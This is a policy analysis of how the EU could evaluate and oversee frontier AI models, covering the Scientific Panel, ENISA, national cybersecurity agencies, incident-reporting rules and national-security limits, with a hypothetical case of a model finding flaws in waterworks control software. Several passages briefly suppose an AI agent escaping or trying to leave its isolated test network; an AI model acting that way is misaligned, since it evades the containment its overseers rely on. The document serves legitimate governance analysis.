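Two older advisory groups have said that Europe needs more than advice. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors independently advises the Commission on science, and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises it on ethics. On 16 November 2026 they published a joint statement on AI, which the Commission called an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

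The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* says in its abstract that traditional guard rails "no longer suffice". The paper calls for Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate and govern AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it, which would require more scientific and technical expertise and better evaluation infrastructure. It also calls for continuous monitoring, independent evaluations, and reporting of incidents and near misses.

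The abstract does not propose an institution to do this. It does not call for a new EU agency, endorse the Commission's planned evaluator or choose between European and national testers. The groups ask for effective enforcement of the AI Act, but do not suggest moving it from the Commission. DG Humana's summary of their four recommendations mentions independent evaluation capacity but not who should provide it.

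Campaigners for an independent agency should therefore be careful about citing the statement as support. It calls for independence from developers and foreign actors, which a well-equipped testing team inside the Commission, a contractor or a group of national institutes could also have. Relying on American contractors or Britain's institute would fit less well with the aim of reducing dependence. The Scientific Panel alone would not be enough, because it has expertise but no infrastructure.

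### What part-time experts can do

The Panel could start work sooner than a new agency could have. The Commission adopted the Panel's rules in March 2025 and appointed its members almost 15 months later. The Panel can also draw on a wider range of people than a new laboratory could afford to employ. If a model shows unexpected ability in virology one month and in manipulation the next, different members can take the lead.

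Panel members' time is limited. The Commission pays them only when it has appointed them to a task that the AI Office requested, although it also covers travel. A member who spends three weeks preparing an alert on their own initiative is not paid for it. This is a strange incentive, because the EU most needs independent scientists to warn about dangers that officials have not noticed. A small budget that the chair could spend without the AI Office's approval would help.

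Part-time members also cannot run a large test programme, which needs a permanent staff like that of Britain's institute. They could run smaller experiments on released models at their own universities, and the Commission can appoint them individually to evaluate a model on its behalf. But a professor appointed this way would still need engineers and computing power, and might have to give up a related Panel task to avoid a conflict of interest.

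Confidential evidence is harder to get because the Panel cannot make a company hand over documents. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, can ask the AI Office to obtain them if at least a third of the Panel agrees. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can ask for more details first.

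If the office agrees and the company complies, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, usually three people in total, may see the documents, and only for a limited time. An alert based on those documents would still need votes from at least 28 members who had not read them.

Strict confidentiality makes sense for a recipe for a pathogen or an unpublished way into a power grid, but less so for every document that a company calls a trade secret. The AI Office could give the full Panel a version that leaves out the dangerous details but includes the test results. Otherwise members would have to trust three colleagues, and some would reasonably vote no.

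The AI Office also controls this access, and it is the body that the Panel may need to criticise. Its officials might refuse a request for a good reason, such as an ongoing investigation, or because they want to avoid evidence that they missed something. The Panel can rely less on the office by using published research and holding hearings, which the chair can request if at least three members want one. Neither would reveal much about an unreleased model.

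### Whether the Panel could direct a testing body

A separate organisation could do the testing that the Panel cannot, and the Commission plans to support one from 2027. The Panel would have no authority to direct it under the current rules. Panel members can help develop evaluation methods and benchmarks and suggest subjects to the AI Office, but they cannot tell the office's contractors which model to test.

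The Commission could give the Panel more influence without changing the AI Act. In the call for the new evaluator, it could require the winner to consult the Panel on a yearly testing plan and to explain any decision not to follow the Panel's advice. Panel members could also review the methods before a major test and read the results before the evaluator published them. They might notice that a test stopped an agent too early, or that nobody was checking for a particular biological risk.

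The Panel should not control the evaluator's daily work. A tester who finds that a model is trying to leave its isolated network has minutes to decide whether to stop the run, and cannot wait for 60 Panel members to vote. The evaluator would need a full-time director clearly responsible for safety and staff, while a small group of Panel members concentrated on priorities and methods. That group should exclude anyone whose employer had bid for the work.

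The arrangement would also make alerts more useful. If the evaluator had to send serious findings to a few designated Panel members as well as to the AI Office, the scientists would no longer depend on the office to learn about them. Providers would have to agree to this by contract before testing began, and some would object to sharing results with outside academics. The Commission could limit what the members receive to a summary of the danger and the evidence for it, enough for the Panel to decide whether to prepare an alert.

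## How an EU evaluator would share work with ENISA and national cybersecurity agencies

A model's ability to break into networks concerns the people who defend those networks as much as the people who regulate AI. If testers find that a model can attack a widely used product, the AI Office has to decide whether to act against the model. The manufacturer, with help from ENISA and the national cybersecurity agencies, has to fix the product before attackers find the same weakness. The AI Office and the cybersecurity agencies work under different laws, and very little in those laws requires them to share what they know with each other.

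### Testing for danger and testing for defence

Under the Action Plan, the planned evaluation capacity would test how dangerous a model is. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre would run the secure platform for testing how useful the model is to defenders.

An EU evaluator and a water company might test the same model on a copy of the company's network for different reasons. The evaluator would want to know whether someone with little training could use the model to take over the pumps, and whether the safeguards would stop them, so it would need people who think like attackers. The company would want to know how many real flaws the model finds, how many false alarms it raises and whether its repairs break anything, which would take an engineer who knows the pumps.

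The European Commission expects the platform's participants to use their own tools and model access keys, pay their own costs and take responsibility for their methods. ENISA would control who gets in and would combine the results. The platform would also include cyber ranges, simulated networks where people can practise without risk to real systems. The Commission prefers to expand existing ranges and would build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies could contribute ranges and might receive combined results in return.

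Participants bring their own keys, so the platform would not give anyone access to a model. A hospital with no agreement to use Claude Mythos could not try it there. Making participants pay will favour large operators, although small ones often have weaker defences. The results will also be hard to combine if everyone chooses their own methods. If one energy company lets a model work for an hour and another for a week, the average of their results means little. ENISA could fix this by publishing a short standard test for every participant to run alongside its own tests.

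Defensive tests can also show that a model could help attackers. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a railway operator's signalling software, an attacker could use the model to find it too. The Commission's plan has ENISA combine such results but does not require it to send the worrying ones to the AI Office. The Joint Research Centre could pass them on, since it helps to run both the platform and the Scientific Panel's secretariat, but this would depend on someone there noticing them.

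### The European Blueprint for structured access

Developers increasingly give their strongest cyber models only to selected users, a practice known as structured access. Euronews (2026) reported that ENISA got restricted access to Mythos only after intense lobbying by Brussels. The Commission objects that developers often do not explain how they choose users, and fears that European authorities and infrastructure operators will have to wait for tools they need.

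Its answer is a guidance document, the European Blueprint for structured access, which it is drafting in coordination with ENISA. The Record called this the Action Plan's most significant measure. The Blueprint should contain:

- criteria for granting access to EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers
- a way of identifying which organisations belong to these groups
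- security conditions for users
- a mechanism through which developers announce planned access programmes early and users share what they learn
- contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access.

The Blueprint will not oblige developers to give anyone access to their models, so it is most likely to influence them through the Code of Practice, which lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer whose model had done alarmingly well in an evaluation could release it first to the organisations in the Blueprint, give them time to repair their systems, and present the staged release to the AI Office as part of its risk management.

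The criteria for access will be difficult to write because every additional user is another account that a criminal could steal, but a short list would leave out the municipal waterworks that most need help. A sensible compromise would be to start with national agencies and security companies that each protect many operators. The waterworks would then benefit from the model without having their own accounts.

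No contingency measure could override an American export ban, and agreements with several developers would not help if the ban covered them all. Running an open-weight model on European computers is safer in this respect, because nobody abroad can switch it off. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure, and warned that local use still requires testing, access controls and oversight. Defenders relying on such a model would probably be some months behind attackers with access to the best closed models.

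The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. A joint purchase could get small countries better terms than they would get alone.

The Commission promised both the Blueprint and the testing platform for the last quarter of 2026. Its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) web page still described them as future work in late August. The Commission does not appear to have published the Blueprint as of early December. It is less clear whether the platform has opened. The tests of Chinese models in October may have been an early use of it or a separate project.

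### What ENISA may do now and what the Commission wants to add

The 2019 Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, made ENISA a permanent agency and sets out most of its tasks. ENISA advises on policy, helps member states build their skills, prepares certification schemes, organises exercises and analyses new technologies. It may help a member state deal with a serious incident if that state asks. It also provides the secretariat for the network of national incident response teams (CSIRTs) and for EU-CyCLONe, the network of national authorities that manage large cyber crises.

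Later laws made ENISA responsible for the EU's vulnerability database and for the Single Reporting Platform, where manufacturers report attacks on their products. ENISA therefore handles a lot of information about flaws and attacks but makes few decisions about what others must do.

On the day the Commission presented the Action Plan, ENISA (2026) published its first recommendations on frontier AI, for national authorities, policymakers and defenders facing "machine-speed threats". CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* reports that one worry among the organisations ENISA consulted was that attackers would have exploits (working ways to use a flaw) before manufacturers released fixes. An evaluator that saw models before release could give defenders some extra time to prepare, if its findings reached them.

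On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2019 law. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for a regulation on the European Union Agency* lists the main additions to ENISA's work: early alerts about cyber threats, a single entry point for incident reports, closer cooperation with Europol and the CSIRTs, and a common service for managing vulnerabilities. The early alerts matter most here because ENISA could use them to turn an evaluator's finding into a warning for the whole EU. None of these additions would make ENISA an evaluator of AI models.

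Governments generally welcomed the proposal but wanted the new operational role explained more clearly. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report from May, records questions about the early alerts, a planned ransomware helpdesk and ENISA's part in the CSIRTs network. Several countries also questioned the cost of lending ENISA two national experts each, a total of 54 people from 27 countries. Others asked the Council's lawyers whether the treaties supported the proposal.

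The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, supported a stronger ENISA provided it also got adequate resources and specialist staff, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*. Ireland took over the negotiations among governments in July. Lawmakers do not appear to have adopted the revised Cybersecurity Act by early December, so the 2019 law still limits what ENISA can do for an AI evaluator.

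### Whether ENISA should be the evaluator

Making ENISA the evaluator would avoid some of the delay of creating a new agency. ENISA already has a legal personality, a director and working relations with every national cybersecurity agency. It would know which products European operators use, and it could send findings straight to the CSIRTs. By September it was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

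ENISA's present mandate would allow it to carry out some evaluations of frontier AI itself. It may analyse how new technologies affect cybersecurity, which would cover a study of what a model can do to a simulated power company. It would struggle to justify testing whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. Lawmakers could widen the mandate, but ENISA would then have to build what is in effect a second organisation within the agency.

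Loss of control overlaps with cybersecurity, so ENISA would face the same division as Germany's two agencies. Its specialists could trace how an AI agent escaped from a test network, but finding out whether the agent would do so again requires people who study how models learn. An evaluator that understood only how the agent escaped could recommend stronger network security but miss why the agent had tried to escape.

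ENISA, like Britain's institute, would depend on the goodwill of the developers it tested, because it needs them to give it and other European defenders access to their models. Unlike the Commission, ENISA cannot demand access for evaluations.

The better option is to make ENISA a partner for the cyber work. ENISA could help the evaluator design realistic networks, tell it which products are common in critical infrastructure, and take over when a finding concerned a flaw in third-party software. A separate evaluator would remain responsible for the model as a whole, including biological and loss-of-control risks. This arrangement would use ENISA's contacts without waiting for a new mandate, but it would depend on the two organisations sharing information, which the law does little to ensure.

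### A worked case: flaws in industrial control software

Suppose that in spring 2027 the EU evaluator tests an unreleased model for an American developer that has signed the Code of Practice. The model finds two unknown flaws in control software made by a German company and uses them to take over a simulated waterworks. About 3,000 real plants in 20 member states use the software, and there is no sign that any attacker knows about the flaws. The developer plans to release the model in six weeks.

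The evaluator reports the flaws it finds to the developer, which commissioned the test. The developer then has to include the evaluator's report with the Model Report that signatories to the code of practice submit before placing a model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The AI Office could therefore wait almost six weeks to hear about the flaws. The code's deadlines for serious incidents are much shorter, but they apply only after something has gone wrong in the real world, so a successful attack on a simulated waterworks wouldn't trigger them. No rule requires the evaluator to warn the AI Office sooner, or to tell ENISA or a CSIRT at all.

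The NIS2 directive offers a good route for reporting the flaws to the manufacturer. Each member state must designate one of its computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) to coordinate vulnerability disclosure. That team contacts the manufacturer, helps to agree when to publish the flaw, and works with its counterparts when the flaw could affect several countries. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which covers the security of hardware and software products, also lets anyone report a flaw to a coordinating CSIRT or to ENISA.

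These reports are voluntary. A university researcher could send one immediately, but an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement might need the developer's permission, and the developer might not want news of a dangerous discovery just before a launch. No rule requires the evaluator to report despite the agreement.

Telling the manufacturer would not necessarily alert the authorities either. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to notify its CSIRT and ENISA simultaneously when it learns of an "actively exploited" vulnerability. The legal definition, quoted by ComplexDiscovery, requires "reliable evidence" of malicious use, which a laboratory demonstration does not provide.

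The manufacturer may not have a duty under the CRA to repair the software. ComplexDiscovery notes that the regulation generally applies only from 11 December 2027, several months after this imaginary test. A responsible company would repair the flaws anyway. Once the regulation applies, the duty to handle vulnerabilities will last only for a product's support period, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, and some waterworks may run older software for much longer.

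NIS2 requires operators to report significant incidents, but the waterworks have had none. A CSIRT can help only if somebody tells it about the flaws. It can then warn the waterworks and suggest temporary protection, such as disconnecting the control system from the internet. This is one of the CSIRTs' ordinary tasks and would probably do more good in the first week than anything else in the case.

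Suppose the evaluator reports the flaws and the manufacturer finishes a repair in three weeks. Many waterworks can install it only during planned maintenance, so two-thirds of the plants will still be vulnerable on the model's release date. The AI Office would need that figure before deciding whether to press for a delay or stronger safeguards. The CSIRTs would need the release date to know how much time the plants have.

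No rule requires them to exchange either fact. Article 78 of the AI Act, on confidentiality, allows the Commission and national authorities to share information and issue warnings, but does not specify when they must do so. An AI Office official could lawfully warn ENISA about a report or leave it unread over a weekend.

The AI Office and the CSIRTs would also be dealing with different parts of the problem, and both could relax too early if each treated the other's success as the solution. The model could still find a third flaw after the first two were repaired. The waterworks would also remain at risk after the model's safeguards were strengthened, because an open model without such safeguards may find the same flaws a few months later.

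The larger committees would not help much at this stage. The AI Board and the NIS Cooperation Group, where national governments coordinate cybersecurity policy, do not handle individual cases. The Scientific Panel could send the AI Office an alert, but the office would have two weeks to respond. EU-CyCLONe could prepare for a possible crisis if its members knew about it.

Informal contacts would probably close some of these gaps. The AI Office and the Commission's cybersecurity policy staff both belong to DG CONNECT, so officials could phone each other. The German and French cybersecurity agencies already work on both AI and cybersecurity. But personal contacts are least dependable when a developer's lawyers insist on secrecy, or when the one person who knows whom to call is away. They may also fail if a national agency's response draws on classified information.

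### If attackers use the flaws

Suppose the developer releases the model on schedule. A month later, attackers get past its safeguards, use it to find the same flaws and shut down waterworks in Bavaria and Poland. Three reporting duties now apply. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the manufacturer's deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the developer's initial deadlines under the code, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the later ones.

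| | Who reports | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The software manufacturer | The coordinating CSIRT and ENISA | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix |
| NIS2 | Each waterworks | Its national CSIRT or supervisory authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report about a month later |
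| Code of Practice | The model's developer | The AI Office | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, then updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

Each deadline depends on someone discovering what happened. The manufacturer's 24 hours start when it learns of the attack, which Addleshaw Goddard notes can be through a customer complaint or a media report. The waterworks will know that its pumps have stopped but may not know that the attackers used AI, and the developer may not know that a customer used its model to attack a Bavarian town.

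The code tries to help developers learn of incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must monitor the media, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a way to report incidents. But a developer in California might still learn of an incident from a newspaper days after a Bavarian response team did. The team would have no duty to tell the AI Office, even though the office could then ask the developer about it immediately.

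Incident notices sent to the EU under the AI Act may also fail to reach the CSIRTs. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to an article linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Act does not require the AI Office to forward such a notice to the CSIRTs, although a break-in by an AI agent can expose the victim's customers just as an attack by a person can.

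If the flaws were in an open-source component, responsibility for reporting them might not fall to a single manufacturer. The CRA puts duties on open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to such software, but they have to report only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). Companies that sell products containing the component would still have to report, but volunteers maintaining a small component in their spare time would not. The authorities might therefore receive several reports from companies and none from the volunteers, who understand the component best.

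The attack would count as a large-scale incident under NIS2 because it caused serious damage in two countries. The CSIRTs would exchange technical evidence, such as the addresses the attackers used, while EU-CyCLONe would give governments a shared account of the situation and help them coordinate decisions. The CRA lets ENISA pass relevant reports from manufacturers to EU-CyCLONe. The Commission takes part in the network during such crises, but the AI Office has no seat of its own.

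That could waste time. The fastest way to slow the attack might be for the model's developer to close the attackers' accounts or block the kind of request they were making. The CSIRTs could ask the developer directly if they knew whom to contact. The AI Office should already have that contact, along with the evaluation that showed how the model attacked the simulated waterworks. EU-CyCLONe's procedures would need to involve the office on the first day, but no rule requires this.

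Afterwards, the AI Board could discuss whether the AI Office should have acted before the release, and the NIS Cooperation Group could examine why so many plants were still vulnerable. If they held separate reviews, each might conclude that the other side should have given a warning.

### Repairing the links

**A shared alert channel** has the most support, at least for incidents. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws. It is part of the Digital Omnibus on data and cybersecurity, which is separate from the bill that amended the AI Act in July. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, ENISA would run the portal, check the format of each report and forward it to the right national authority. A waterworks, for example, would keep its existing deadlines under NIS2.

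National governments want to keep control of the design of the EU's single portal for reporting cyber incidents. *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that member states would have a formal role in designing and overseeing the portal, which would preserve companies' direct ties with national regulators. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that governments had agreed their position on the wider bill, which still needs Parliament's agreement to become law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

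In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry group DIGITALEUROPE asks lawmakers to include the AI Act, build the portal on the CRA's Single Reporting Platform, and adopt one report template and compatible deadlines. The companies it represents would have less paperwork, but authorities would benefit too. If the manufacturer, the waterworks and the AI developer all used the same portal, ENISA could notice that their reports concerned the same attack and alert both the CSIRTs and the AI Office.

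An incident portal would not help when the evaluator finds a flaw before any attack, because there is no incident to report yet. The Commission could cover such cases in its 2027 call, without waiting for Parliament, by requiring the evaluator to inform the AI Office and a coordinating CSIRT within 24 hours of confirming a serious flaw in another company's product. Developers would have to accept this requirement before testing began. They have good reasons to keep details of their own models confidential, but a much weaker claim to secrecy about a flaw in a German company's software.

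A developer that disliked the condition might choose a different evaluator. To prevent this, the AI Office should include the same duty in the standards it is drafting for all external evaluators under the Code of Practice. Those standards already cover independence, and needing a client's permission to warn a water utility, for example, would limit an evaluator's independence.

The channel would hold information valuable to attackers, so most recipients should see very little of it. An alert could identify the product, how urgent the problem is and any temporary protection. The CSIRT and the manufacturer would hold the details of the attack, and the AI Office would get what it needed to assess the model. The evaluator should also ask the CSIRT whether anyone has already reported the flaw, since frontier models will often find the same flaws.

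**Liaison staff** could interpret these alerts. The Action Plan doesn't provide for any, but the AI Office and ENISA could each lend the other one or two people. The ENISA specialist would recognise when an evaluation report described a product used in thousands of plants. The AI Office specialist could explain to the CSIRTs whether a model would find more flaws of the same kind or had found this one by chance.

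These people would need deputies, as well as written permission in advance to share confidential information in an emergency. Without that permission, they would spend the first day asking for it. If the revised Cybersecurity Act brings 54 national experts to ENISA, governments could choose a few who understand AI evaluations, which would help the evaluator work with national agencies. However, some governments already object to lending experts at all.

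**Joint sessions** of the NIS Cooperation Group and the AI Board are the closest of the three repairs to official policy. The European Commission asks member states to assess the preparedness of critical infrastructure through the Cooperation Group and, "as appropriate", together with the Board. It also wants the group to revise its guidance on vulnerability disclosure. That revision is a good opportunity to cover flaws found by AI evaluators, including those found using a model that is not yet public.

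The two groups meet too rarely to manage an emergency, so they should use their meetings to settle difficult questions in advance. For example, a CSIRT may want to keep a flaw secret until most plants have installed the patch, while the AI Office may need to give the developer reasons for restricting its model. The groups could agree who decides in such a case and how long the flaw can stay secret. ENISA could then test the agreement in one of its regular exercises with the evaluator, a model developer and a few waterworks.

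## What national security law keeps out of an EU body's reach

A cybersecurity agency can share details of a flaw in a waterworks' software fairly freely. It may be unable to share what its country's intelligence service has learned, for instance that a foreign government is using a particular model to break into ministries. The service may also be using that model in its own operations. An EU evaluator would want to know both, but EU law gives it no right to be told.

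### What the treaty and the AI Act exclude

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Chambers' *Quo vadis CSA2*, a legal commentary on the revision of the Cybersecurity Act, notes that leading authorities read this as reserving the power to legislate on national security to the member states. Under Article 346 of the other main treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no government has to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm the essential interests of its security.

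The AI Act repeats the limit in Article 2(3). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work. A civilian agency such as Germany's BSI therefore has the same protection as a spy service when it does national security work. The article also excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left the paragraph unchanged.

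The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, explains that a system used for both national security and ordinary policing must still comply with the Act. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, whereas the systemic-risk duties apply to model providers. A developer could not remove a commercial model from the AI Office's supervision by selling a copy to an army. A version built for and offered only to the army would probably fall outside that supervision.

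The Court of Justice defines national security more narrowly than governments would like. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on national rules requiring telecoms companies to keep customer data, it described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The general and permanent risk of serious crime falls under public security, on which the EU can legislate. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to public security.

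A criminal gang's use of a model to extort money from hospitals would normally fall within the EU's remit, while an intelligence file on a foreign government's plan to disable the power grid would fall within a member state's. But the attackers might use the same model in both cases, and the people who first notice an intrusion seldom know who is behind it.

The Court also held that the exception covers only what the state does itself. If a government imposes duties on private companies, EU law applies and judges can review the measure. Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with this case law because it does not distinguish between public and private bodies. No court has ruled on this question for AI models, so a government that ordered a developer to hide a test result from the AI Office could not be sure that a court would uphold the order.

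### What an evaluator could still find out

Neither an EU evaluator nor the AI Office could make France's foreign intelligence service reveal whether somebody had used a commercial model against a French ministry. The evaluator could still run the model against a simulated power company without any government's permission, and the AI Office could require the developer to explain how its safeguards work and how criminals had got past them.

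The developer's records are a harder case, because they might show which accounts belong to an intelligence service and what its officers asked the model to do. If the AI Office demanded those records, the government would invoke Article 2(3), and the Commission would reply that it was regulating a private company. The government would have the better argument for keeping its targets secret, but the Commission would have the better argument for obtaining information about the model itself, such as whether the developer had also made a version with weaker safeguards. The Commission needs that information much more than it needs to know the targets.

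Not knowing what attackers are trying to do would hurt the evaluator more. It might spend months testing attacks on banks while a hostile service was preparing to attack railways. National agencies could reduce this problem by giving the evaluator a list of systems to test without explaining why each was on it. They could add a few that nobody was worried about, so that the list revealed little.

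Article 4(2) does not stop governments from cooperating voluntarily. In its Action Plan, the European Commission promises a working group on the security risks of using frontier AI in defence and in systems with both civilian and military uses. Member states would sit on it with ENISA and the European Defence Agency. The evaluator could learn a good deal from this group, but governments would decide what to tell it.

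### How close the national agencies are to the spies

Governments have placed their cybersecurity agencies at different distances from their intelligence services.

| | Where it sits | Link with intelligence services |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI (France) | In the defence and security secretariat, under the prime minister | Separate from them, but works with them and the military cyber command during crises |
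| BSI (Germany) | Under the Interior Ministry | Separate from them, but has a legal duty to support them |
| CCN (Spain) | Inside the National Intelligence Centre, the CNI | Part of the service, whose director also heads it |

France deliberately separates cyber defence from spying and attack, so ANSSI can tell a company about a weakness without being the organisation that might exploit it. Its work still passes through a secretariat that coordinates national security policy. ANSSI would probably share its own test results readily but leave out anything from the intelligence services.

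The BSI is a civilian agency that grew out of the cipher office of West Germany's foreign intelligence service. Its ministry also oversees the domestic intelligence service, so a minister could have one agency that wants to publish a finding and another that wants to keep it secret. The BSI's place in Germany's new AI institute makes that conflict more likely to involve frontier models.

Spain's CCN, which is part of an intelligence service, would find it hardest to separate what it knows as a defender from what its parent service knows. It protects public administration and runs the response team for that sector, while INCIBE, a civilian institute, helps companies and the public. An EU evaluator could send a finding about a private Spanish company to INCIBE and avoid the intelligence service at first, but a finding about a ministry would go to the CCN.

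An agency's place in government is only a rough guide to what it will share. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and still publishes frequent warnings. An agency inside an intelligence service may also have more to share, because it sees attacks that a civilian body would miss. In practice, it differs from a civilian body because somebody else can veto what it passes on.

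Agencies may also know little about a new model. In April 2026 POLITICO asked officials at eight national agencies in Europe about Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only the BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Some of the others may have preferred not to discuss their contacts, but lack of access was probably a bigger obstacle than secrecy at that point.

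### When an intelligence service wants to keep a flaw

When a government learns of a new software flaw, its cybersecurity agency wants the manufacturer to fix it, but its intelligence service may want to keep it secret and use it to read a terrorist group's messages or enter a foreign ministry's network. If the manufacturer publishes a fix and the target installs it, the intelligence service loses that access.

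The best-known example of the danger is EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had used for years to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool the following month. In May, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals, German railways and Renault factories. Many victims had not installed the patch, and an earlier warning would have given them more time to do so.

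There is a serious argument for keeping some flaws secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the manufacturer and estimated that outsiders would find only about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. At that rate, a service that kept a flaw secret would usually not expose its own citizens to an attacker who had found the same one.

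Frontier AI weakens that argument. If several companies' models can search the same code, a flaw that one model finds today may turn up in a criminal's search next month. The RAND estimate is no longer reliable because it dates from a time when skilled people did most of the searching. An intelligence service would have to assume that its secret would last a much shorter time.

Some governments have rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Britain's GCHQ published an outline of its process in 2018, under which officials presume they should disclose a flaw and must justify keeping it. European governments have generally published less about their procedures, so an EU evaluator that sent a flaw to a national agency could not be certain how it would be handled.

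In October 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, about 50 security experts warned in an open letter that governments could use manufacturers' early reports of unpatched flaws for spying. They asked lawmakers to prohibit authorities from using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack.

An EU evaluator would need a similar safeguard for its own discoveries. It could report each flaw to the manufacturer and the national response team at the same time, so that no agency could keep it from the manufacturer. An intelligence service might still exploit the flaw for a few weeks, but it couldn't prevent the repair. The evaluator's contract should also forbid it to withhold a flaw at a government's request, except for a short, fixed period if early disclosure would endanger people.

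Testing at EU level has an advantage because the EU has no intelligence service that breaks into foreign networks, so an EU evaluator would have no reason of its own to keep a flaw secret. A national institute would always have colleagues elsewhere in government with such a reason.

### What happens to a classified finding

Even when a government decides to share a secret, the rules for handling it could make it hard to use. The EU has four levels of classification: Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Anyone who handles information at Confidential or above must have a security clearance and a need to know that particular information. Their own country normally carries out the background checks, which can take months.

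In its first year, an evaluator that hired 40 people might therefore have only a handful who were cleared to read an agency's warning. Some of the best candidates might never get clearance, perhaps because they had lived abroad for years. The Scientific Panel would have a worse problem, since a majority of its members must approve an alert and few professors have clearance.

Staff must also keep documents classified at the higher levels in secured areas and use only computer systems that a security authority has accredited. These rules make it hard to use classified information when testing frontier models, because most closed models run on the developer's servers or in a commercial cloud, often in the United States. A tester could not, for example, include the classified plan of a Polish power station in a prompt to one of these models.

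The developer could install its model inside an accredited European facility, but it would have to trust the evaluator to protect the model's very valuable weights. Open-weight models avoid this problem because the evaluator can run them on its own isolated machines. For closed models, the sensible approach is to run the test on a fictional power station with the same weaknesses as the real one. The agency would check privately that the imitation was close enough, and the test itself could remain unclassified.

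Rules on further sharing can cause even more delay. The body that created the classified information, known as the originator, controls where it goes. Suppose the BSI gives ENISA a classified report that a model has helped attackers break into a German ministry. ENISA might want to tell the AI Office, or a response team in Slovenia whose government uses the same software. If the BSI had limited the report to ENISA, ENISA would need German consent. If part of the report came from an American service, Germany would have to ask the United States before consenting.

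Classification also applies to whole documents, so a 50-page evaluation with one Secret paragraph becomes Secret, even if the other 49 pages contain ordinary test scores. Authors can avoid this by putting the sensitive paragraph in a separate annex. When they write the full version, they can also write a short one for wider release that leaves out the source.

Cybersecurity teams already do something similar with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share unclassified information. An EU evaluator should use those labels for most of its work and classify only the few findings that need it. It would need a team of perhaps five or six people with security clearance to receive secret warnings and turn them into tests that everybody else could run.

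### The 5G precedent

EU governments have pooled sensitive assessments before, even on a matter central to national security. In March 2019 the Commission asked them to examine the security of 5G, then the new generation of mobile networks. The concern was that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE could let Beijing spy on European networks or shut them down.

Each member state assessed its own networks that summer. In October the NIS Cooperation Group published a joint assessment, which governments had prepared with the Commission and ENISA. The group warned about suppliers that a non-EU government could influence, but named no company or country. In January 2020 it agreed on a "toolbox" of recommended measures, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers. The whole process took about ten months.

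Secrecy did not prevent any of this. According to a later Commission document quoted in Industrial Cyber's *EU publishes second report on member states’ progress in implementing Toolbox*, some countries based their public decisions on Huawei and ZTE partly on assessments by their intelligence services, while others made theirs confidentially. Governments could evidently contribute a conclusion to a common process without sharing the evidence for it.

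The joint report shows that governments will describe a danger together in general terms. They could agree on it without naming anyone, so it doesn't show that they would tell each other about a particular break-in.

The toolbox was not binding, and governments applied it unevenly. According to ECIPE's *5G Toolbox in 2025*, they shared a method for assessing risk, but each national authority decided whether a risk existed in its own country. In June 2023 the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, published official figures showing that 24 member states had adopted or were preparing the necessary legal powers, but only 10 had used them to restrict suppliers.

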